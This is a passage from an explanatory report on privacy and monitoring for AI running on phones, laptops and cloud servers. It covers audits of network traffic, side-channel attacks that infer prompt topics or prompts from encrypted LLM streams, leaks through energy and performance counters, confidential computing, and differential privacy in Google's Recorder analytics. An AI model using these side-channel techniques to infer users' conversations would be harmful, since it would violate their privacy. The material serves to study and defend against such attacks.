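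Magid's slides match each Apple feature to the addresses it contacted and the data it sent. Siri contacted two groups of Apple servers and sent data that included messages, active apps and location. Apple's writing tools contacted relays that lead to Private Cloud Compute. The slides list no address and no data for Image Playground, the image generator, but by September 2026 Apple's text gave it as an example of a feature that uses Private Cloud Compute. Apple has rebuilt its models since Magid's audit, so the findings may not describe the current Siri either.

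Traffic capture also suits software that runs downloaded language models on a laptop, whose usual appeal is that prompts never leave the machine. An auditor could enter 100 prompts of 50 characters one day and 100 prompts of 5,000 characters the next. If the software uploads 40 kilobytes on both days, it is probably sending data that doesn't depend on the prompts, such as version checks. If the second day's total is instead 535 kilobytes, the increase matches the 495,000 extra characters, and the auditor has strong evidence, without decrypting any packets, that the prompts are leaving the laptop.

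If no upload is observed, the evidence is weaker, because the software may upload only once a week or after a crash, or compress the text so well that the upload is hard to notice among other traffic. Disconnecting the laptop would show whether the model works offline, but not whether the software saves prompts and sends them when the connection returns.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

The laptop test works because TLS barely changes the length of a message. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

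size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the original message, the ciphertext is the encrypted one and C is a small constant. A server that hosts a language model usually streams its answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If C is 100 bytes, the token "money" with a space before it makes a message of 106 bytes, and "is" with a space makes one of 103. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi, can record these sizes and the gaps between messages.

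McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether these records are enough to recognise a topic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Then they trained classifiers on the sizes and timings, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

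The researchers gave each classifier a single score, out of 100%, for how many target conversations it caught and how many of its alarms were correct. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. For most models, the sizes revealed much more than the timings.

Nearly half the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, but the share would be much smaller for someone monitoring a whole network. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to a case where only one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic. They estimate that for 17 models, an eavesdropper could catch 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

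The researchers acknowledge that this projection should be treated with caution. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected share of alarms that are correct falls from 100% if the eavesdropper tries to catch a fifth of the targets to 10.5% if they try to catch half. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test conversations would produce the 10.5% figure. Even with no false alarms, a test of that size cannot rule out a true rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 harmless conversations would set off ten false alarms, while the one real target would set off at most one correct alarm.

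An eavesdropper can also watch the same person for weeks. With one false alarm per 1,000 conversations and a catch rate of 20%, someone who asks about the topic ten times sets off two alarms on average, compared with 0.01 for someone who has ten conversations on other topics. The attack also improved with more training data. It is probably poor at identifying a person from one question, but much better at building up suspicion about someone over many conversations.

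McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed defences, while some others had declined or hadn't replied. OpenAI adds random text of varying length to each streamed message, and Microsoft adopted the same method. On one model that Microsoft hosts, this padding reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%.

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) concludes that the remaining risk is no longer practical. That may be right, given how quickly false alarms accumulate, but Microsoft is assessing its own service, and the attack still does far better than chance. Two alternative defences, sending tokens in groups of five and mixing in fake messages, reduced the attack's score by similar amounts in tests on another model. The fake messages typically double or triple the traffic.

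Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects several related studies. One exploits speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking the guesses. Correct guesses arrive together, so the traffic shows which parts of the answer were easy to predict. When the model's answers had little randomness, the researchers could identify a user's prompt from a set of 50 with more than 75% accuracy, compared with 2% for random guessing.

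None of these attacks applies to a model that runs entirely on the phone, because it streams nothing over the network, but its telemetry can still leak information. If the mushroom app sends a message each time a user taps "wrong answer", anyone on the same network may be able to count the taps. A wristband that sends one fixed-length snapshot a day reveals little through its timing. The app could also send one daily message padded to a fixed length, but the operator would then learn of an urgent fault up to a day late. Power use and performance counters can also leak information to someone with closer access to the device.

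### An operator that blinds itself

TLS protects a request on its way to the server, but the server's operator can normally read it on arrival. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes a design meant to prevent even Apple from reading requests. The phone first uses remote attestation to check that a server is running software on a public list. It then encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address. Apple's load balancers, which choose servers, receive only the information needed to direct the request to the right model. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

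A server that writes prompts to a log keeps the data it was meant to delete, so Private Cloud Compute has no general-purpose logging. Engineers have to specify in advance which log entries and metrics may leave a server, and several layers of review check these for user data. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* includes source code for the program that filters the logs. Apple's staff can't open a remote command line on a server or attach a debugger to it, even during an outage.

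This makes some faults much harder to diagnose. Suppose the model starts answering long Portuguese requests in Spanish. No server crashes, response times stay normal and the answers are about as long as before, so the metrics could match those of a healthy service. An engineer who received a complaint couldn't look up the request, because the server would already have deleted it.

The engineer could try to reproduce the fault with test prompts, which is easy if the user described it well but slow if the user said only that answers are "sometimes strange". The engineer could also add a metric for whether each answer is in the same language as its prompt. But Apple would have to review the metric and publish the new software, and the metric would cover only later requests, like a counter added to the wristband. Apple's servers have plenty of storage and a fast connection, but Apple accepts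 this limit because it makes the logs much harder for anyone to misuse.

Outsiders can check some of Apple's claims. Apple committed to publishing the software for every production server within 90 days of adding it to a public log. It also posts SOC 3 reports, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's controls. The latest report covers a period that ended in April 2026. These reports concern the system that provisions the servers, so they don't directly test what happens to each request.

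In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Until then it had run only in Apple's own, as InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) notes. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the same requirements as before but says the full set of protections would be phased in over the summer preview. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* pointed out that outsiders couldn't yet inspect the new arrangement.

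Google has a similar system for some Pixel phone features. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) explains that the system connects the phone to sealed servers through remote attestation and encryption, and claims that not even Google can access the data. Pixel's Recorder app uses the system to summarise transcripts in more languages.

### When someone breaks into the telemetry store

Most operators keep readable telemetry, and other people may get hold of it. In December 2024, the German magazine Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, disclosed that Volkswagen's software subsidiary Cariad had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed in Amazon's cloud. For about 460,000 of the cars, the data included precise locations, accurate to about ten centimetres for Volkswagens and Seats and about ten kilometres for Audis and Skodas. The hackers got into the data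 store with keys they found in a copy of an internal program's memory, a kind of file that engineers use for debugging.

A position accurate to ten centimetres shows whose driveway a car is parked in overnight and which clinic it was outside on a given day, while one accurate to ten kilometres shows roughly which town it was in. Collecting less data would have made the keys less useful to a thief, though it wouldn't have protected them.

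To study how batteries age, for instance, engineers need charge levels, temperatures and the number of charging sessions, which a car can report without coordinates. If they also want to compare regions, the car can round its latitude and longitude to one decimal place, or about 11 kilometres of latitude, before sending them. Six decimal places, about 11 centimetres, would identify the driveway where the car is parked. Deleting positions after 30 days would limit someone who stole the data to one month of each car's movements.

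Rounding doesn't make a car anonymous. If only one car travels between two villages every Thursday, someone who knows about the trip can still find that car in the data. Rounding also makes some engineering questions impossible to answer. If a faulty charging station is damaging batteries, rounding to 11 kilometres may give it the same position as 20 other stations, and the engineers won't be able to tell which one to repair.

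## Measuring compute use, and what the measurements leak

The time a model takes to answer and the battery charge it uses are among the easiest things to measure, because nobody has to read any content. However, built-in meters are often less accurate than they look. Attackers have also used detailed readings to work out passwords and encryption keys, even though such measurements seem harmless to report compared with a car's position.

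### The quantities

Latency is the time from a request to the finished answer. A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then writes the answer token by token (decoding). Time to first token mostly reflects prefill, while tokens per second usually describes decoding. If a phone produces its first token 2 seconds after the request and finishes a 300-token answer at 20 seconds, it decodes for 18 seconds at about 17 tokens per second. Dividing 300 by the full 20 seconds gives 15, so two correct reports of the same run can differ if they define tokens per second differently.

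A device can decode at a decent speed and still take a long time to produce its first token. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the same 258-token prompt on four devices. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra decoded at 10.8 tokens per second, but only after spending 91 seconds processing the prompt (prefill). An iPhone 16 Pro finished prefill in half a second. The researchers attribute the Samsung's delay mainly to a software setting they chose to limit heat, which splits the prompt into small pieces.

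Peak memory, the most memory an app holds at any moment, matters because the operating system may shut down an app that takes too much. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, found that the shutdown happens at around 6 gigabytes on an iPhone 17 Pro, which has 12.

Utilisation is the share of time a processor is busy, but a busy processor isn't always doing useful work. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran language models on phones' neural processors (NPUs), chips designed for AI calculations. The main processor still used up to 30% of the measured energy, largely because it kept checking the NPU's status.

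Energy is power multiplied by time, and one watt for one second is one joule. A device that draws 6 watts for 20 seconds uses 120 joules. If it generates 300 tokens in that time, it uses 0.4 joules per token. But if it would have drawn 4 watts while idle, generating the tokens added only 40 joules, or about 0.13 joules per token. Either figure can be useful, as long as the report specifies which one it is.

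Most of this energy turns into heat. When a chip or the device's shell gets too hot, the device lowers its clock speed, which is called throttling, and each token takes longer.

### Where the readings come from

On any device, an app can time its answers and count its tokens, and it can usually measure its own memory use. Other readings depend on the hardware and on what the operating system lets apps read. The last column of the table covers Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras.

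| Reading | Phone | Laptop with a neural processor | Nvidia Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Battery current and voltage on Android; battery level on an iPhone | Graphics chip's power from its driver; main processor's energy, often only for administrators | Power sensors on the board |
| Utilisation | Mainly developer tools | The operating system's performance monitor | Nvidia's tegrastats tool |
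| Temperature and throttling | Battery temperature on Android; a four-level warning on an iPhone | Chip temperatures and clock speeds, through monitoring programs | Chip temperatures and clock speeds |

Phones have a fuel gauge chip that measures the battery's voltage, current and remaining energy. *Validation of Internal Meters of Mobile Android Devices* (2017) explains that Android apps can read these values through the BatteryManager interface. The values cover the whole phone, including the screen and every other app.

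iPhone apps get much less. Geyko and colleagues could read only the battery level, which changed in steps of 5%. Their phone's battery holds 55,600 joules, so one step is about 2,800 joules, enough for 23 answers at 120 joules each. Tummalapalli and colleagues saw an iPhone 16 Pro drop from 100% to 95% over 20 long answers and projected about 400 answers per charge. If that phone also reports in steps of 5%, the projection rests on a single step, and the true number could be much higher or lower.

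Cai and colleagues obtained separate energy figures for the main processor, graphics chip and NPU of Android phones with Qualcomm chips. To do so they rooted the phones, which means removing the operating system's limits on what software may do. That works in a laboratory, but an operator can't ask customers to root their phones.

On laptops with an Nvidia graphics chip, the program nvidia-smi reports the chip's power draw. Intel's main processors have an interface called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which estimates energy use for parts of the computer such as the processor cores and the memory. *DeepTheft* (2023) lists five such parts, and none is an NPU alone. Engineers can see how busy a laptop's NPU is, but they often have to infer its energy use from a larger total. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) notes that nvidia-smi gives no useful power data on a Jetson, so software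 reads the board's own sensor.

### Sampling error

Suppose a small model runs ten times a second to check for a sound. It draws 5 watts for 10 milliseconds in every 100 and nothing in between, so its average power is 0.5 watts. A monitor reads the power once a second. Exactly ten cycles pass between readings, so each reading falls at the same point in the cycle, and the monitor records either 5 watts every time or zero every time. Over an hour the model uses 1,800 joules, but the monitor reports 18,000 or zero, and taking more readings at the same interval doesn't correct the error.

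About a tenth of readings taken at random moments would occur while the model is running. The average of 100 such readings would typically be within 0.15 watts of the true average. It is better to use a meter that adds up energy continuously, so that software only has to subtract the starting total from the final one.

In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) found gaps in nvidia-smi's power readings after testing it on more than 70 graphics processors. On the A100 and H100, both data-centre models, the program updated its reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covered only 25 of those milliseconds. When the researchers ran a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the error in its measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short pauses, so that the readings fell on different parts of the load, cut this to below 5%. The readings on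 the RTX 3090, a consumer card, had no such gap.

Slow sampling probably matters less for long answers from a language model. Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, found that average power varied by less than 5% between answers of very different lengths, which suggests a fairly steady draw. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) sampled power every two seconds on a Jetson. That may be enough for long runs, but it would give only one or two readings for a two-second answer.

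### Testing built-in sensors against external meters

A sensor can also give the wrong value, however often software reads it. In *Accurate Calibration of Power Measurements from Internal Power Sensors on NVIDIA Jetson*, Shalavi, Khoshsirat and colleagues (2023) compared readings from the internal sensors of four Jetson models with external measurements. They connected an oscilloscope and a current probe between the power adapter and each board, then ran tasks such as playing video and recognising images.

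The boards' built-in sensors missed up to half the power. The gap was nearly constant for each board, so a simple formula could correct it. For the AGX Orin, actual power is about 1.02 times the reading plus 3.1 watts. The sensor therefore misses 44% of the power when it reads 4 watts (7.2 actual) but only 15% when it reads 20 watts (23.5 actual), so it is most misleading for light loads. With the correction, the error was within 3% on all four boards.

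Newer boards have the same problem. Liao and colleagues compared the built-in sensor of a Jetson Orin Nano Super with a meter at the board's power input, and the sensor read about 76% of the true power. The board drew roughly 13 watts in their main tests, so the gap would be about 3 watts, close to the result for the AGX Orin.

Yang and colleagues found that errors in nvidia-smi's power readings for graphics cards were mostly within 5% but differed even between cards of the same model. Each card's error was consistent, so nvidia-smi can reliably compare two programs on one card but not two different cards. An operator should therefore compare each device with its own past readings before concluding that one uses more power than another.

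Even an external sensor can miss part of a device. Tummalapalli and colleagues report an average of 1.87 watts for a whole Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, running a language model on an attached Hailo-10H NPU, but their own table lists its idle power as about 3.5 watts. Liao and colleagues measured 6 watts at the power input of the same type of hardware running a similar model. The 1.87-watt figure probably leaves out part of the board. If so, the 0.27 joules per token calculated from it is also too low.

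### Slowdown from heat

Speed tests that last a few seconds can be misleading about longer use:

| Device and processor | Peak or early speed (tokens per second) | Speed when hot | Change | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro, graphics chip | 40.5 | 23.7 | −41% | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra, graphics chip | 12.2 | 10.4 | −15% | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5, main processor | 5.7–5.9 | 4.4–4.5 | −24% | Liao and colleagues |
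| Raspberry Pi 5, Hailo-10H NPU | About 16 | About 16 | None | Liao and colleagues |

The two studies used different models and prompts, so the speeds in the first two rows aren't comparable with those in the last two. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested only one phone of each type. The Samsung ran with its screen off and with the settings that limit heat, so it might well slow down more in ordinary use.

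The phones generated 20 long answers with one-second pauses between them. Most of the iPhone's slowdown happened within the first four. Its thermal state was "warm" from the third answer to the sixteenth and "hot" after that, but its speed fell only from 25.0 to 23.7 tokens per second between those two states. An operator who saw only the change from "warm" to "hot" might expect a much bigger slowdown.

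In 30-minute runs, the Raspberry Pi's main processor started throttling after 14 to 17 minutes, so a ten-minute test would have missed this. The NPU stayed at around 55 °C and didn't slow down.

A device running at full speed can also get less done before it overheats. In one *EnerInfer* (2026) test, a device running its NPU at the default speed produced 690 tokens in 40 seconds before its shell reached the temperature limit. At a slower, energy-saving setting, it produced 1,784 tokens in 165 seconds.

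Heat may affect answers as well as speed. Heavybit's *Why On-Device Inference Needs Custom Observability* describes a plant identification app whose users complained of wrong answers that its developers couldn't reproduce. Chris Karani, who founded a company that monitors models on phones, blames the hot weather where people used the app. The article gives no measurements, and throttling by itself slows a model without changing what it calculates. But an app may respond to heat in ways that do change its answers, such as switching to a smaller model, which *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) suggests when a phone gets too hot. Unless the app records the switch, developers testing it on a cool phone won't find the cause.

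### What compute use says about behaviour

Compute measurements are a good way to detect that a model has stopped working. A stalled model typically still occupies memory but produces no tokens. If the processor is idle, the model may be waiting for something, and if the processor is fully busy, the program may be stuck in a loop.

Compute measurements can also reveal competing work. When Liao and colleagues made another program occupy all four cores of the Raspberry Pi's main processor, a model on that processor decoded 45% more slowly and used more than twice as much energy per token. A model on the NPU slowed by only 12%. Heat can cause a similar slowdown, but a device that slows down while it is still cool is probably running another program.

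Unexplained power use might come from an intruder's software. If a security camera draws 6 watts all night in an empty warehouse, someone may be using it to mine cryptocurrency, or it may be installing an update. An intruder who uses little power, or runs software only when the camera is already busy, would be much harder to notice.

An operator can sometimes tell from energy use that a model has changed. In *EdgeReasoning* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters used about a seventh as much energy per token as one with 14 billion on the same type of Jetson. But different models can use almost the same amount. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) reports 0.93 joules per token for Gemma-2-2B and 0.96 for OLMoE-1B-7B. Their average power was 11.7 and 8.5 watts respectively, so an operator who measured both energy per token and average power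 could tell them apart.

Without a record of each device's configuration, an operator could also easily mistake a change of runtime for a change of model. In one of Cai and colleagues' comparisons on an NPU, one runtime processed prompts at 1,464 tokens per second and another at 115, although both decoded at about 23.

An independent power meter could also help catch invented reports. Liao and colleagues' Raspberry Pi drew about 4.6 watts with a model loaded on its NPU and 6.6 while answering questions about photos. If such a device reports 100 answers but a meter at the socket shows only ten periods of higher power, most of the answers are probably fake. A reading from the device's own sensor is weaker evidence, because whoever faked the answers could fake the reading too.

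None of this shows whether an answer is any good. For one photo and prompt at a fixed resolution, Liao and colleagues found that the energy of an answer on the NPU closely followed

E = 10.3 + 0.386N joules,

where N is the number of tokens. A 120-token answer therefore takes about 57 joules. If one such answer correctly warns that a mushroom is a death cap and another describes it as a delicious field mushroom, both have the same length and use about the same energy. By the test for reports, the energy reading can't separate the harmful answer from the harmless one. The classifier in the mushroom app is even less informative, because it typically does the same calculations for every photo.

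Answer length can still hint at a change in the model's behavior. Refusals are often short, so if answers suddenly get longer after an update, the model may have started answering requests it used to refuse. The cause could also be users asking for longer texts.

### What the monitor takes from the model

Measuring uses some of the resources it measures. A monitor that draws an average of 0.05 watts uses 4,320 joules a day, which is about 8% of the iPhone 17 Pro's battery, or enough for 36 answers at 120 joules each. Some methods use far more. *BatteryLab* (2022) found that showing a phone's screen to remote testers raised the phone's median current from 160 to 220 milliamps.

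Detailed timing can slow a model down. To time each part of a training step, Geyko and colleagues had to make the phone finish one part before starting the next, so it could not overlap them. The separate times added up to 2 to 8% more than an uninterrupted step took.

Memory is a bigger risk when the model already uses most of it. In Geyko and colleagues' tests, the highest memory peak the app survived was 5.7 gigabytes, just under the limit. A monitor using another 400 megabytes could have made iOS shut down the app, causing the crash it was meant to record. Karani's team wrote the core of its monitor in Zig, a programming language that gives close control over memory, so that the monitor would not compete with the model.

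Sending five four-byte readings, taken ten times a second, uses about 17 megabytes of bandwidth a day per device. Summaries are far smaller but miss some short problems, so a sensible compromise is to hold the last few minutes of detailed readings on the device and save them only when something goes wrong.

### How resource counters became a security problem

A chip's power use depends slightly on which instructions it runs and which numbers it processes. Over many repetitions, these differences can reveal secrets that the software processes, such as encryption keys, but they are too small to show whether an answer about a mushroom is right.

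*Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes PLATYPUS, an attack by Lipp and colleagues that used Intel's RAPL interface, a built-in energy meter that ordinary Linux programs could read at the time. An attacker therefore didn't have to open the computer or attach any equipment. By statistically analysing variations in the readings, Lipp and colleagues could distinguish between instructions and estimate how many bits of a number were ones. According to *SleepWalk* (2025), the attack could also extract encryption keys.

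Information about AI models can leak in the same way. DeepTheft uses the processor's energy readings to work out a neural network's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged. These readings are meant for managing power, but they could expose an architecture that a developer keeps secret.

Performance counters on graphics chips, which developers use to find out why an app draws slowly, can also leak private information. *EavesDroid* (2023) summarises an earlier study in which researchers used counters related to how Android phones draw the screen to infer login details that people typed, with an accuracy above 80% on several models. The counters contained no text, but they changed with what was on the screen.

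Intel and AMD responded by removing ordinary programs' access to the energy counters on Linux, as *Uncovering Software-Based Power Side-Channel Attacks on Apple M1/M2 Systems* (2023) reports. Intel also added a filter that mixes random noise into the readings and changes how often they update. The same paper reports a similar leak on Apple's M1 and M2 chips and recommends similar defences.

Android 16 QPR2 lets phone makers limit the commands for profiling the graphics driver to developer tools and apps built for debugging, according to the Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering*. This makes the counters harder to misuse, but the main reason Google gave in *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) was to reduce how much of the driver a hostile app can reach and attack.

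Vendors can restrict access to an energy counter, but power use can still leak through response times, which are hard to hide. SleepWalk describes an attack called Hertzbleed that exploits this. When a processor reaches its power limit, it lowers its clock speed and calculations take longer, so someone who can time them gets an indirect power reading.

The restrictions also affect legitimate monitoring. According to DeepTheft, an ordinary program that reads Intel's energy counters on Linux now gets zero, so a monitoring program that doesn't check for this could report that a laptop's model uses no energy. An operator can ask for administrator rights, but a bug in the monitor would then put the whole laptop at risk, and most users would be wise to refuse such a request from an ordinary consumer app.

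The alternative is to estimate energy use from how busy the processor is. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* warns that these estimates can drift from the true value when a language model runs for a long time, because throttling changes the clock speed. The estimates are therefore least reliable when a device overheats, which is when an operator is likely to need them most.

Attackers usually need fine detail, but operators can often work with totals. An operating system could give an app one energy figure per answer, and random noise would mostly average out over 20 seconds. But anyone who knew the formula for Liao and colleagues' Raspberry Pi could still infer from a reading of 87.5 joules that the answer was about 200 tokens long. Hourly totals would hide the length of individual answers in a busy hour, though they would still reveal that a camera had worked all night. They also wouldn't show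 operators which answer had made a phone overheat.

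## Collecting statistics without seeing any one person's data

Adding up readings over an hour hides individual answers, and adding up reports from many phones hides individual people, but totals can still reveal one person's data. Suppose an operator learns that the mushroom app failed on 37 of 1,000 phones last week. Then Anna, who owns one of the 1,000 phones, has her data deleted, and the corrected total is 36. Anyone who sees both totals and knows about her request can tell that the app failed on her phone.

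Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to results before anyone sees them. If the operator had received 36.4 and then 37.1, the difference would reveal little about Anna, and both numbers would still be good estimates of how often the app fails.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Analytics in Practice*, give the standard definition. Let M be a procedure that uses randomness, and let X and X′ be two datasets that differ in a single piece of information, such as Anna's report. For every possible output O,

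Pr[M(X) = O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) = O] + δ.

At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so adding or removing Anna's report can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. The δ is a tiny allowance for results that exceed this limit. In their tests, Srinivas and colleagues set δ to one in 100 million.

Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's data and thinks there is a 50% chance that the app failed on Anna's phone. Ignoring δ, the result can raise the attacker's certainty to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε):

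| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) describes ε = 10 as a reasonable guarantee for machine-learning models and ε = 1 as a strong one. A model with ε = 10 may leak very little in practice because real attackers rarely know everyone else's data, but ε = 10 by itself guarantees almost no privacy.

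Differential privacy deliberately makes results reveal little about any one person. Two fleets that differ only in Anna's phone produce nearly the same spread of results, so a result reveals little about whether the app failed for her. The probability of any result can differ between those fleets by a factor of at most e^ε. For a group of k people, that limit grows to e^(kε), so a fault on thousands of phones can still be easy to see.

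### Noise on the device and noise after the sum

With local noise, each phone randomly alters its own report before sending it. With central noise, someone adds up the true reports and then alters only the total. Central noise gives much more accurate results but normally requires people to trust whoever does the adding.

Randomised response, a technique from survey research, is the simplest kind of local noise. Each phone reports whether the app failed, and its answer is correct with probability p. The probability that it reports a failure is therefore p if the app failed and 1 − p if it did not. The definition allows these two probabilities to differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so p can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 0.731 at ε = 1.

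If the app really failed on 1% of phones, the share s that report a failure is

s = 0.01 × 0.731 + 0.99 × 0.269 = 0.274.

Most of those reports are false. Only 2.7% of the phones that report a failure really had one, so a single report is weak evidence about its owner. But the operator knows how often phones lie and can recover the true rate r from s:

r = (s − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = (s − 0.269) / 0.462.

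Dividing by 0.462 also magnifies chance errors. With n phones, the variance of s is s(1 − s)/n, or 0.199/n. The division multiplies this by 1/0.462², or 4.68, which gives 0.93/n. For a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the variance must be 0.001², or one in a million, so the operator needs about 930,000 phones.

Without any noise, the variance would be 0.01 × 0.99/n, or 0.0099/n, and 9,900 phones would be enough.

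With central noise, a program counts the failures and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose probability density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit away from zero. One phone can change the count by at most one, so it can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, the noise variance is 2. The estimated rate is the noisy count divided by the number of phones, n, so its variance is 0.0099/n + 2/n², and the operator needs about 10,100 phones.

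| Method at ε = 1 | Variance of the estimated rate | Phones needed |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.0099/n | 9,900 |
| Central noise | 0.0099/n + 2/n² | 10,100 |
| Local noise | 0.93/n | 930,000 |

Central differential privacy requires only 200 extra phones to offset the noise, because the noise is added once regardless of fleet size, whereas under local differential privacy every phone adds its own noise.

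Srinivas and colleagues found a similar gap on real phones when they collected histograms of network response times at ε = 1. With local noise, the shares were off by about 2 percentage points in total, roughly ten times the error of the other methods. They note that this error may still be acceptable for many purposes.

Google's keyboard, Gboard, also benefited from switching to central noise. Its developers want to learn popular new words without learning anyone's private ones. According to *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025), the older method used local noise at ε = 10 per device per day, took weeks and often found no new words in languages with few users. The new method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, per device per week. It also reaches more devices, so central noise doesn't account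 for all of the improvement.

### Central accuracy without trusting the collector

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method for computing a sum without revealing the numbers that go into it. Suppose three phones hold the values 1, 0 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 412, 87 and 655, the phones might send 500, 243 and −741. The server can't recover the individual values, but when it adds the three numbers, the secrets cancel out and the sum is 2. Real protocols use remainders after division by a fixed number, so that the size of the number a phone sends reveals nothing about its value.

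If the third phone loses its connection, its secrets no longer cancel, and the other phones must help the server remove them. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) says that Google has been limited in how widely it could use such protocols because phones must stay online through several rounds of messages.

Secure aggregation also reveals the exact sum, so the problem with Anna's deleted data remains. A dishonest server could invent 999 phones, subtract their known values from the total and read the report of the one real phone. Phones can guard against this by each adding a little noise, so that the total has as much noise as if it had been added centrally. But if most of the phones are fakes that add none, the total has too little noise to protect the real ones.

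Another solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. A program inside a TEE can decrypt the reports, add them up, apply central noise and release only the result. Before sending anything, each phone uses remote attestation to check which program is running. A TEE can also run much more complicated programs, including a language model, but its protection depends on the security of the hardware.

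### Google's Recorder system, step by step

Recorder is an app for Google's Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. Its developers want to know, for instance, whether people use it for reminders or for business meetings, which simple counts of button presses can't show. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a system that answers such questions without letting anyone at Google read the transcripts. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, announced its use in Recorder on 30 October 2025. It works like this:

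1. The user turns on "Improve for everyone" in the settings. The app then selects some of that person's transcripts for upload.
2. The phone gets an encryption key from a key service that runs in a TEE. It checks that the service's software appears in a public log designed to reveal any tampering. It also checks the log for the access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data and their privacy settings.
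3. The phone encrypts the transcript, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. When an analysis starts, the key service gives decryption keys only to programs that match the policy and run in TEEs.
5. Gemma 3 4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, reads each transcript and assigns it to a topic. The software resets the model after each upload, so nothing carries over from one person to the next.
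6. Another program counts the topics, adds noise and releases a histogram. The published example uses ε = 1.
7. The key service keeps track of which data the analysis has used, so Google can't repeat the analysis and average out the noise.

Google publishes the code for every part that affects privacy, so outsiders can rebuild the programs and check that they match the entries in the log. This lets them verify for themselves which programs can decrypt the transcripts.

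The analyst can change the question without changing the policy. Suppose the analyst asks the model, "Does this transcript mention Anna's divorce?" If only one transcript does, the true count is 1 instead of 0, and the noise hides that difference as well as it hides any other difference of 1.

The program also has to limit how much one upload can add to the counts, because the noise must be large enough to hide the biggest possible contribution. If the limit is too low, the program discards real data, and if it is too high, it adds more noise than necessary. When the analyst doesn't know a good limit, the system estimates one as the 83rd percentile of contributions in a sample of uploads.

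Even this estimate needs added noise to protect privacy. Cheu and colleagues describe an attacker who mixes Alice's upload with 82 fake ones that mention only a "normal" topic and 17 that also mention an "embarrassing" one. The exact 83rd percentile of topics per upload is one if Alice mentions only the normal topic and two if she mentions both, so it would reveal whether she mentioned the embarrassing one.

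Recorder's published example counts topics, but the same steps could help measure quality. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest having a language model in the TEE compare Recorder's summaries with the transcripts. The histogram would then show developers how often that model judges a summary to be wrong, though its judgments could be mistaken.

### One upload or one user

Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate unit of privacy, so the guarantee hides whether any one upload is present. Lagzdin and Ramage instead describe the example as "user-level ε = 1", which would mean it hides all of one person's uploads. Tandon also uses "user-level" in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a set of Google slides.

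Both descriptions are correct if each person contributes at most one upload to a histogram. Cheu and colleagues explain that developers who want a guarantee per user per week have to schedule uploads carefully. If Recorder uploads once a week, hiding one upload hides that person's whole contribution for the week. But if Anna contributes five uploads to one histogram, the guarantee for her as a person weakens to ε = 5, and the highest certainty about her rises from 73% to 99.3%.

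Lagzdin and Ramage don't give Recorder's upload schedule, so readers can't confirm the user-level claim, or the period it covers, from their post alone. Google plans to remove the dependence on the upload schedule by putting an identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload, which would let the program in the TEE group a person's uploads and limit them together.

### What the hardware can't guarantee

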